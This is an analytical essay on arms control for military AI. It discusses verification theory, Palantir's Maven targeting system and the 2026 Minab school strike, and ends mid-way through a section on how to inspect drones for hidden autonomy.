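# Arms control for military AI: AI in internal computer systems, the reach of an autonomous weapons ban, and crisis communication at machine speed

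## Arms control and military AI: the terms and the problem

Arms control is agreement between rival states to limit their weapons or the way they fight. Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from software that plans deliveries of spare parts to weapons that choose their own targets. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without producing a treaty, and no treaty limits any other military use of AI either.

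Arms control is harder for military AI than for missiles, partly because software is harder to count. A ballistic missile in a silo is large and stays in one place, so satellite photographs are enough to count it. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles by treaty and relied on that kind of counting. Satellites cannot count the programs on a military server. The building looks the same whether the machines inside run the payroll or rank targets for an air strike, and an operator can copy, alter or delete a program in minutes. Much military AI runs on internal ICT (information and communications technology) systems, which are the computers, networks and software that a force operates for itself and that outsiders cannot see into.

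### What arms control does and how states check it

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines arms control as any agreement between states that restrains a weapon at some stage of its life, from research through production to use in battle. A ban forbids a weapon, as the treaties on anti-personnel land mines and cluster munitions do. A cap limits the number of weapons a state may have. New START, between the United States and Russia, capped nuclear arsenals until it expired in February 2026. Other agreements restrict only how weapons are used, like the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities. Non-proliferation treaties act earlier, by keeping the underlying technology from spreading. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi, writing about nuclear risk, prefer an older and wider meaning, "all the forms of military cooperation between potential adversaries". That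 meaning includes confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of a missile test, which lower mistrust without limiting any weapon.

Whether an arms control agreement is legally binding matters less than one might expect. Armies used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement, has restrained missile exports. Lamberth and Scharre think countries comply mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that a breach by one side almost always led to a breach by the other.

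If each side's restraint depends on what the other does, each needs to know what the other is doing. Verification is how one party checks that another keeps an agreement. A state may use its own satellites and spies, as both superpowers did under SALT I, the 1972 agreement on strategic missiles. States may also admit inspectors, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do. Under the land-mine and cluster-munition treaties, states only have to declare what they have done with their stockpiles. Some agreements, including the 1925 Geneva Protocol on poison gas, have no formal checks.

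### What makes a limit attractive and workable

Lamberth and Scharre drew their account from a longer study, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The study surveys attempts at restraint from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties and sorts the causes of success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a state weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, a term used loosely to cover needless suffering, indiscriminate killing and the danger of upsetting the political or military order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it, whether rivals can see that they do, and how many countries have to join.

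A weapon's military value usually matters more than its horror in deciding whether states give it up. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet nearly every state has given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals, because nothing else does what a nuclear weapon does. The clarity of a rule matters almost as much. In 1899 states outlawed gas fired in projectiles, but the wording allowed German troops to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Rules that armies cannot reliably obey also fail. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War, until German crews lost their way in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended.

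The survey's most encouraging case is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which has held. States could not foresee how lasers would develop, so they banned weapons designed to blind people permanently, without specifying power or wavelength. The case also shows a weakness in the theory, because a weapon's horribleness is much easier to assign once the outcome is known than to predict for a new technology. Scharre and Lamberth concede that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one, and that states' sense of which weapons are inhumane depends on history and is not always logical.

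AI does badly on most of these counts. It is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and Lamberth and Scharre compare a rule of "no AI" to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "no industrialization". Such a rule would have no clear boundaries, and a great many countries would have to follow it. They think limits on particular uses are more realistic, as with the laser ban. Even then, a "smart" weapon can look exactly like a "dumb" one, and if the difference is in the software, a state can install the forbidden version after inspectors leave.

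They offer four ways around the problem. States could accept intrusive inspections, perhaps with devices that monitor the software for changes. They could limit physical features instead of intelligence, for instance by banning all small armed drones, whether autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. States could also write rules for observable behaviour, such as how an uncrewed ship acts near other vessels, or control the specialised chips on which large AI models run.

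Only some of this helps with a program on a server. Such a program has no size or payload to limit, and its behaviour stays inside the network. Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. That leaves inspections and control of the hardware. Hardware control works mainly while developers train a model, because running a finished model takes far less computing power. For software already in service, arms control therefore depends on whether a state would let a rival's inspectors in.

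### Why states refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal what an enemy could exploit. For example, someone who visits a base to confirm that it holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. The usual explanation for the lack of arms control, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete in their view because a state that is keeping its word can prove it by allowing inspections.

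They work the idea out in a model with two states. One may arm in secret. The other watches, and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. In each period the first state can pay a cost k for a chance λ of acquiring the new weapon, and its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. A deal without inspectors can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

S is the value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the next period. The left side is the most a cheat can lose, because its rival will withdraw the deal's rewards when it discovers either the attempt or the finished weapon. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

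An example with invented numbers shows how much speed matters. If S is 2, G is 10, k is 0.1 and δ is almost 1, a state with a 10% chance of success per period will keep its word if its rival would detect about 39% of attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the rival needs to detect about 94% of attempts. A force can change software far faster than it can build missiles, so an agreement on software would need very good detection.

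Inspections raise τ, as intended, but they also raise what the inspecting state could gain from attacking. A workable deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no deal exists. Without this trade-off, the model always produces a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state could allow near-perfect monitoring at no risk to itself.

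The historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build in yards that spies can watch. They failed to limit air and land forces, which would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty did not want foreigners to learn how low its stocks had run. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, largely because the places they wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. The United States, which was trying to overthrow him, took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

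The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the INF Treaty, shows how the trade-off between verification and secrecy can be eased. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final arrangement was much narrower. At a missile plant, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

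Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their cases make up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off may not explain all of that spending, but the cases show that governments worried about the trade-off and often said so in writing.

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests poor prospects for AI arms control. They expect a capability to need more intrusive inspection if it is small, quick to produce at many sites or similar to civilian goods, and software is all of these. They also expect inspection to be a greater security risk when other secrets are nearby. On a military network those secrets are on the same machines, so an inspector confirming that a banned targeting program is absent has to look through everything else there. Better satellites, the most effective remedy in the Cold War, do not help with this. A neutral third party could carry out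 the inspection, and Lamberth and Scharre hope for software checks that confirm one fact and reveal nothing else. But American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, so a state has reason to doubt that a neutral inspector will stay neutral.

### Telling a military use from a civilian one

Coe and Vaynman treat the difficulty of inspection as varying from weapon to weapon. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe try to predict how difficult a given technology will be to inspect. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so "dual use" alone explains little. Their first variable, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, judging by its physical form, how it is developed, how forces deploy it and how quickly it can be converted. Their second, integration, is how widely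 and cheaply the technology spreads through the armed forces and the economy. A rival has to inspect more closely when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and its inspections reveal more when the technology is highly integrated.

They apply the scheme to 24 weapon technologies. Some of these changed character over time, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
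| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space weapons since 1970: talks but no agreements |

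Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance. Vaynman and Volpe graded the cases themselves, and found that 23 of the 29 strongly support their theory. The dead zone rests on five cases, and for one of them, motor vehicles, the table lists no agreement and mentions no talks. I still find the pattern hard to dismiss, mainly because when some technologies moved between corners, their outcomes changed too.

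Missiles are the best example. A proposed freeze on them failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded eight years later, and the two papers disagree about why, although Vaynman is an author of both. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets: in the early 1960s Soviet space launchers and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and pads, but by the end of the decade the missiles were in silos. The first explanation implies that researchers should look for better instruments for monitoring military AI, while the second implies that states might first have to build it in a recognisable form, for instance by fixing its permitted functions in hardware that nobody can rewrite, an option Lamberth and Scharre mention.

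AI is not among the 29 cases because Vaynman and Volpe count only weapons and the platforms that carry them, not technologies that merely improve other arms. Their conclusion that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" is therefore an extrapolation, though a natural one, since an army can use the same kind of model as a bank, in dozens of roles. The conclusion may also be too coarse, because "AI" covers systems that pose different inspection problems, such as a guidance program inside a missile and a database that suggests targets.

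### Two centuries of agreements

The best count of how often states have accepted real checks comes from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. The Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the database, which covers arms control agreements since 1817. The first version appeared in June 2024 and an enlarged second version a year later. The second version holds 128 agreements in six linked datasets, with separate records for features such as the weapons covered and the mechanisms for checking compliance.

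Wan, Tefera and colleagues sort arms control agreements by oversight in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026). Despite the title, their data run from 1817 to 2021. The top category covers agreements under which somebody other than the state itself can confirm compliance. The next covers agreements in which states report on themselves, followed by those that provide only for consultation and those with no oversight provisions. The last group is the largest, at nearly 40%. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, and its expiry in February 2026 left the two largest nuclear arsenals without formal monitoring.

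The work came out of a two-day research event and deserves some caution. The count gives a minor regional accord the same weight as a treaty between superpowers. The examples of independent verification include the SALT agreements, even though each side monitored the other by satellite. An agreement without oversight can still succeed, as the laser ban did, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how many agreements states have broken. Still, the drop after the 1990s is too steep for these problems to explain.

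Why it happened is less clear. Wan and colleagues think verified treaties need mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, good monitoring makes trust unnecessary, so a lack of trust cannot fully explain it. A commentary from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) argues that the limiting factor is domestic support for keeping an agreement going. Coe and Vaynman had already answered that argument. They say domestic hawks object because the inspections on offer are too weak to reassure them, and stronger inspections would expose too much. If they are right, winning over a parliament will not save an agreement on military software that nobody can safely check.

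Wan and colleagues fear that arms control for military AI will end up like that for biological weapons, with signatures and voluntary reports but no verification. They propose following the Oslo Process, in which a group of states left the stalled UN talks on cluster munitions in 2007, set a deadline, allowed votes and produced a ban that 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues believe the norm still gave states more to lose by using them. The CNAS survey, by contrast, cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that a ban can hardly count as successful if the states that make or use the weapon have not joined.

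They also hope to act before armed forces depend on autonomous systems. It is already partly too late to do so for software inside military networks. Their article opens with an example, the AI targeting platform that US forces used against Iran in February 2026.

### Software in the network and software in the weapon

The physicist and peace researcher Jürgen Altmann had drawn a line between these two kinds of military AI some years earlier. Altmann (2020), in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, a brief for the Toda Peace Institute, argues for preventive arms control, which means limiting a military technology before forces deploy it. The brief goes through the main fields of military research, from hypersonic missiles to gene editing. On AI it lists uses that range from logistics and the analysis of sensor data to early warning of a nuclear attack, and raises the possibility that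 AI could one day go from supporting decisions to making them. Limits on all this meet "many difficulties", Altmann writes, insofar as the applications would sit in internal ICT systems. AI in autonomous weapons is another matter, because a ban on the weapons could keep it out. (An autonomous weapon, in the brief's terms, selects and attacks targets without further human involvement once someone has activated it.)

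The argument takes up two sentences, and the first is better supported than the second. A ban on autonomous weapons has an advantage over a ban on military AI because it covers a specific function of a physical object. Somebody has to build the weapon, move it and fire it, and others may see the results. But the autonomy in a drone is also software, and Altmann acknowledges elsewhere in the brief that systems that consist of software raise "very difficult problems of definition and verification". Verifying limits on the new technologies in advance would require inspections at any time and place and extensive monitoring of data traffic, which Altmann doubts that armed forces, industry or the public would accept. For autonomous weapons, the brief therefore suggests that investigators may have to examine attacks after they happen. Vaynman and Volpe also place drones in the dead zone from 2006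 onward.

A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, though investigators would at least have wreckage and witnesses. It would also leave out most military AI, because it applies only to weapons that act without people. A program that recommends a target for an officer to approve would not be covered, however little time the officer spends on the decision.

Whether a limit could work thus depends on the particular use of AI, and three questions bring out the differences:

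- **What would be limited?** It could be a weapon, a function of the software, the computing power behind it or the conduct of the people who use it. The limit has to be clear enough that both sides would recognise a violation.
- **Who could detect a breach?** A rival might manage it from outside, with satellites or intelligence. Otherwise the job falls to inspectors, the company that supplies the software, or investigators who arrive after an attack.
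- **What would checking expose?** The inspected force has to weigh what else a rival would learn, and whether the rival could use it in a war.

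## The Maven Smart System: AI inside a military computer network

US forces used the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, against Iran in February 2026. It runs on classified networks and shows on one screen the intelligence about a target, the weapons that can reach it, and the approvals that a strike needs. Maven is a decision-support system, which means it analyses data and recommends actions to people who then decide. Outsiders know an unusual amount about it for a secret system, because officials have demonstrated it in public and some of its builders have talked to journalists.

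### One target, from sensor to strike

The clearest description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It relies on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is an earlier study of how the US Army developed the system. The table follows both accounts and uses an invented target, a missile launcher parked beside a road.

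| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor feeds** | Collects drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents | Chooses which data to display |
| **Detection** | Draws a yellow box around a possible launcher | Confirms or corrects the label |
| **Fusion** | Shows the launcher on a shared map with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces | Checks the detection against the other evidence |
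| **Nomination** | Carries the detection into a digital workflow as a proposed target | Selects the detection and puts it forward |
| **Pairing with a weapon** | Ranks the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel | Picks one |
| **Approval** | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approves or rejects the strike |
| **Strike** | Transmits the order, then shows video of the result and stores the damage report | Fires the weapon and judges the damage |

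Machine learning matters most at the detection step, where the Pentagon wanted help because its drones and satellites collect far more pictures than its analysts can look at. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Fusion also saves labour. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the programme, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

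Palantir later added large language models, starting with Anthropic's Claude. Users can question the model in ordinary language. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that such models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help suggest courses of action. Another Palantir tool lets users build new functions on top of a language model without writing code, so Maven's capabilities are not fixed.

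Public evidence indicates that a person is involved at every step, but that person works from what the software displays. An analyst who confirms a yellow box will not notice a launcher that the model missed. An officer choosing from a ranked list of aircraft has little reason to read the whole list.

### From drone video to 100,000 users

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, when intelligence analysts were spending 16-hour days watching drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps then helped turn the image-labelling project into a targeting system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles and soldiers tested each version, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets.

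Scarlet Dragon also produced the best-known measurement of Maven's effect. Probasco reports that the corps, using a targeting cell of about 20 people, matched the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and much of the evidence comes from interviews with people who built or used the system. Even a tenth of the reported saving in staff would be large.

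Later claims are harder to interpret. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. He was probably describing different tasks, but he did not explain how he arrived at either figure. All these numbers measure speed or staffing, not how often the targets were correct.

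The system has grown quickly. The Pentagon's 2024 contract with Palantir for Maven had a ceiling of $480 million, which officials raised to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. All the US combatant commands, which run operations by region or function, were already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A senior Pentagon official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

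Allied armies use Maven through NATO's command structure, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026), a Romanian report drawing on Politico Europe. Poland has gone further and bought the system for its whole armed forces, as Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026) and other news articles reported. The five-year contract, signed on 27 November 2026, is worth about $300 million.

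### The war on Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, or one about every 86 seconds. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before the system existed. By September Stanley credited Maven with helping to hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The extent of that help is unclear because the Pentagon has not published how many of these targets the software detected and how many were fixed sites that analysts had listed years before.

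An elementary school in the southern town of Minab was on such a list. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit it on the first day and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest public account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on unnamed officials, including some directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

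The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main US military intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst recorded changes there in 2019, but in a system that did not connect to the main database. Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, but apparently none of them included the analyst's note.

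Staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left little time for checks. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, expected the software to flag stale intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. A specialist team might have reviewed the site for risks to civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such teams by roughly 90%. Central Command had one specialist left instead of ten, and nobody from the team looked at Minab.

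Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the work, it has already caught some. This suggests that the check that staff had been counting on was technically possible, though it doesn't show that Maven malfunctioned at Minab.

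Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said that the strike had not breached Anthropic's policies because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as quoted by Amnesty International USA. By then, the Pentagon had ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their work for it, after a dispute over the terms of Claude's use. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, had said publicly of AI tools in general that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported.

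The Pentagon has published no findings on the Minab school strike. In March Hegseth announced a formal investigation and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. By then the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted to restrict Hegseth's travel money until he released it, but Newsweek reported in late November that it was still secret. UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

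Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether an algorithm raised the school's priority or Maven only passed on an old error. The public also does not know what the approving officer saw, how long the officer spent on it, or whether anyone used Claude on that target. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image of that age would date from about 2019, after the walls and the football pitch had appeared. Either the image was older or poorer than the report suggests, or somebody misread it.

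### Four possible limits

If the United States and a rival agreed to restrain systems like Maven, they could ban a single function, such as the nomination of targets by software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader definition that would cover Maven even though Maven fires nothing itself. The paper proposes extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning, carries the risks that come with it (such as misidentifying targets), and uses it to make or advise on decisions about lethal force, with or without human supervision. This definition works for deciding which systems deserve scrutiny, but a ban needs a sharper line, and Maven has no clear one between detecting an object and nominating a target. In Stanley's public demonstration, a few mouse clicks turned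 an object on the screen into a detection in the targeting workflow. A government could therefore say that its software only detects objects and that its officers nominate the targets.

The evidence of a breach would be the program, its settings and the models connected to it. The armed force holds all of these, and Palantir's engineers can presumably see some of them. A rival's inspector at a terminal might learn very little, because Maven changes what it displays according to the user's role and clearance. That feature lets the Pentagon share the system with allies, and it would also let the Pentagon show an inspector a version without the banned function. A force could also run the banned program outside Maven and import its results, since Palantir has shown Maven taking in detections from other companies' AI.

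Mandatory human approval would be easier for governments to accept, since the United States says it already works this way, but it is the weakest of the four limits on its own. By Amodei's and Cooper's accounts, a person approved the strike on Minab, so the rule would have changed nothing there. Its value depends on how much time and information the person has. Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

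A stricter rule could require a minimum review time for each target, a recent photograph or a second reviewer. Only records inside the system, which the force itself holds, would show whether officers had complied. Even those would show only that someone's account had clicked "approve", which is weak evidence that anyone thought about the decision. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026) that using Maven for targeting directly, without human review of its suggestions, would be "a big deal". A rival would have no obvious way of noticing this, because a strike that a person weighed for an hour looks the same from outside as one that software approved by itself.

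A major advantage of a cap on targets per day is that a breach would be visible outside the network. The country under attack can count the strikes, commercial satellites can photograph the damage, and in this war the United States announced its own totals. A cap might also have helped at Minab, where the officials blamed the rush. But observers would be counting explosions, and that number can differ from the number of targets. The school was one target hit by two missiles, and a naval base with 40 buildings could be one target or 40. A cap would also restrict all bombing, whether or not AI was involved, and a force could still prepare a long list in peacetime and work through it at the permitted rate.

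It is also hard to see who would enforce a cap, since Iran could not have retaliated with 1,000 strikes a day of its own. A cap might hold between two equally strong air forces, but each would still want to break it on the first day of a war, when a large surprise attack is most effective.

The other rules would depend on compulsory logs, although the logs would limit nothing directly. A useful log would record the data behind each target, the version of each model, what it recommended, who approved the strike and how long approval took. It would probably answer most of the open questions about Minab. A breach would be a missing or altered entry, which only the party keeping the log could notice. A government could reduce the risk of tampering by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log with a neutral body. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents and would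 no longer match if anyone changed the log afterwards, but it could not prove that the original log was complete.

Palantir, the supplier, is unlikely to be able to substitute for an inspector. It has staff with security clearances at Central Command's headquarters who keep the software running, but they work under American secrecy rules. Poland's arrangement is even tighter. Its defence minister says that the keys, servers and information will be "in the exclusive possession of the Polish military", according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. That is sensible protection against a foreign company, but it also means that only the Polish military would hold evidence of a Polish breach.

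Logs therefore look much more useful for accountability at home than for arms control, because a parliament, a court or a military investigator can in principle demand a log and a rival cannot. In practice, though, the Senate has not yet obtained even the Minab report.

### Why the network resists inspection

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at an American national laboratory, cite this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and say there is no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behavior from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that other experts would accept as conclusive.

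Maven would be hard to regulate even before anyone inspected its models, because it does so many jobs. Stanley told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. His office also supplies targeting staff with data on logistics and personnel, and he told Harper that supply chains were the next priority. An agreement that allowed AI for moving spare parts but banned it for choosing targets would have to separate those uses within one program that has 100,000 users. In one respect Maven is harder to control than the technologies in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, since even its permitted uses are military and secret.

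Maven also has no single place to inspect, because it runs partly on commercial cloud servers and partly on machines that the Pentagon sends forward to its forces. Stanley's plans include "data centers in a box" that fit on trucks and ships, and equipment small enough for a backpack, which would analyse drone video without an outside connection. Monitoring large computing sites would not reveal what these small machines run.

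An inspector's findings would also go out of date quickly. During the war Stanley's team met Central Command's requests for new commercial data in less than 24 hours. In one Scarlet Dragon episode soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and the developers altered it. A force would be foolish to give up such improvements, but an inspector who approved the software on Monday could say little about the version in use on Friday. A model's performance can also drift without any change to the code, because conditions no longer resemble its training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that operators may not detect this.

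Deleting software, such as a targeting program, in front of inspectors proves almost nothing, because the state may have another copy that it can reinstall in an afternoon. If it saws up a missile instead, it needs months and a factory to replace it.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much damage this does. In the invented example, detection could still deter cheating when the chance of acquiring the weapon was 20% per period. Above about 21% no deal holds, even if the rival detects every attempt, because the cheat too often has the weapon before punishment arrives. For a program that already exists on a disk, the chance is close to 100%. The inequality then reduces to

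S ≥ G − k/δ

and the probability of detection, τ, drops out altogether. Better inspectors would not help. The deal holds only if the advantage from cheating, G, is hardly larger than what the two sides save by cooperating, S.

If both sides have a copy of the program, the one that cheats first may lead for only a few days before the other reinstalls its own, so G may be small. Two rivals with equally good software might keep an agreement that neither could verify, much as states have kept the ban on blinding lasers. But the first day of the war on Iran suggests that a lead of a few days can be worth a great deal, and most rivals are not evenly matched.

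Inspection would also reveal far more than it was meant to check. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. An inspector who traced how the software arrived at one target would see which satellites and intercepted signals contributed, and so what the United States can and cannot detect. The same screens show where friendly forces are, which weapons are in range and how much fuel the aircraft have. A rival could use nearly all of this in an attack. It could also learn which vehicles the detection models tend to miss, and paint its own vehicles to avoid detection.

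Software could hide some of this, since Maven already filters what each user sees. But the inspected side would control the filter, so an inspector who could not see behind it would have to take that side's word for what it hid. Governments also withhold information that is much less sensitive. When DefenseScoop asked whether moving Maven to a new management office might disrupt its use, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

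## Inspecting an armed drone for hidden autonomy

An armed drone ought to be easier to inspect than Maven because an inspector can walk around it, but whether it needs an operator to attack depends on its software. Suppose two rival states have banned autonomous weapons but still allow remotely controlled armed drones. One state shows the other's inspector a drone with a camera, a computer, two missiles and a radio link to a control station. An operator at the station watches the video, selects a target and orders the launch. With different software, the same drone could search an area, select a target and launch a missile by itself.

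### What the outside shows

Inspectors cannot tell the remotely controlled version of the drone from the autonomous one by looking, because both have the same camera, computer and missiles. A weapon's appearance can at most suggest that it is autonomous. Gubrud (2014) points out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator is presumably meant to act alone. But a vehicle with a radio link may be able to attack without using it. Altmann's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) gives the example of guard robots at the Korean demilitarised zone, which had an option for autonomous shooting that apparently nobody used.

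Changing a drone's software can take very little time. On 24 February 2026 the American company Anduril flew its YFQ-44A, a combat drone for the US Air Force, with mission software from another company, Shield AI, then switched to its own software without landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The flight did not test autonomous attack. The switch was possible because the Air Force has a common software architecture, intended to let its drones accept software from different suppliers.

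A ban on all armed drones would be much simpler to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and the points under the wings where missiles attach. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would prefer such a ban for that reason, but around 40 countries already owned armed drones by 2024, and Altmann does not expect those countries to give them up soon.

### How neutrons gave a missile away

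Inspectors under the INF Treaty faced a similar-looking problem. The Soviet Union planned to turn some bases for the SS-20, a missile that the treaty banned, into bases for the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the treaty. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that an SS-20 could be hidden inside one. To tell the missiles apart, they settled on the number of nuclear warheads, three on the SS-20 and one on the SS-25, which a canister could not conceal.

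The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of a history of the treaty's inspections, describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base of each kind and measured the fast neutrons coming through the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. On later visits, a missile whose reading was within 50% of the benchmark counted as permitted. If the difference was larger, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

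A tolerance of 50% should be enough to distinguish three warheads from one, since three warheads of similar design would emit roughly three times as many neutrons. Inspectors learned very little else about the missile from the measurement. New START inspectors later used neutron detectors from Sandia National Laboratories to confirm that objects the other side had declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

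The drone's forbidden feature is a pattern of data in its memory, which gives off nothing while the program is idle. Fujimoto and Benz's complaint that AI has no equivalent of the neutron test applies here too, even though the drone, unlike Maven, is a physical object. A treaty can also fail despite good instruments, as the INF Treaty did when the United States and Russia abandoned it in 2019.

### Finding out what the AI can command

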